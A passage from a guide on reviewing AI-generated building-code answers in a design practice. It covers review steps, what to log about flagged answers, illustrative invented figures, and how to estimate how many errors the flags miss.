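| 6. Send it to a named reviewer | The reviewer calculates 60 people, sees that this exceeds the limit of 49 and confirms two exits | Untested for flagged AI answers |
| 7. Sample unflagged answers | Each month the reviewer checks a random selection against the codes that govern those projects | Standard statistics, but no test in a design practice |

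The third step matters most here and doesn't use a confidence score. It fails if the project record names the wrong edition, so the reviewer should confirm the edition in the city's own documents. Under the AIA's risk tiers, a final code interpretation needs this review even when the tool raises no flag.

The full procedure would be excessive for a question about how to lay out a door schedule. A practice could use steps 5 and 6 only for flagged answers and for anything that determines a life-safety requirement, and leave the rest to the designer's judgment and the monthly sample. It should also keep step 4 short. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw scores on every step of the reasoning checked less, so designers might rely on a screen full of marks instead of checking the answer.

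### What to log

To learn whether its flags work, the practice needs to log, for each answer, the question, the project, the model and threshold in use, whether a flag appeared and what it named, whether anyone opened the source and for how long, what the designer finally used, and the reviewer's verdict. The invented figures below show what the log might contain after 1,000 answers.

| Measure | Result | What it helps to show |
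|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | A sudden change suggests that the model, the documents or the mix of questions has changed |
| Source openings | 90 of 150 flagged answers (60%), 85 of 850 unflagged (10%) | Whether flags steer checking |
| Corrections | Designers corrected 27 flagged answers, and the reviewer found 33 more errors | Whether checks find the error |
| Errors in the unflagged sample | 5 of 100 | How many errors the flags miss |

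In this office, checks of flagged answers had caught 60 errors by the time the reviewer finished, but designers on their own would have caught only 27. Designers opened 60% of the sources, so they may have missed many of the other 33 errors because they didn't open the source. If they had opened nearly every source and still missed 33 errors, the practice would have to look at the quality of the checks. The links might have led to the wrong edition, for example.

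The unflagged sample makes it possible to estimate recall. Five errors in 100 suggest about 42 among all 850 unflagged answers, so

recall ≈ 60 / (60 + 42) = 59%.

With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. The practice can combine several months of samples to narrow the range, as long as it starts again whenever it changes the model or threshold.

The rate at which designers open the sources of flagged answers should be compared with the rate when no flags are shown. In the survey about the human-resources assistant, 52% of respondents said that they never or rarely clicked its sources, so a low rate may reflect the staff's habits rather than the flag. To measure how often designers open the sources of low-scoring answers without a flag, the practice could first run the tool for a few weeks with the flags computed but hidden, while the reviewer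 still checks every high-risk answer.

The log will also change the behaviour it records. Staff who know that managers count their clicks may open a page and close it again, so the practice should look at team totals and at how long pages stay open. It should also check for repeated questions. Otherwise, a designer who asks about the same exit four times until an answer comes back without a flag would look the same in the log as one whose first answer had no flag.
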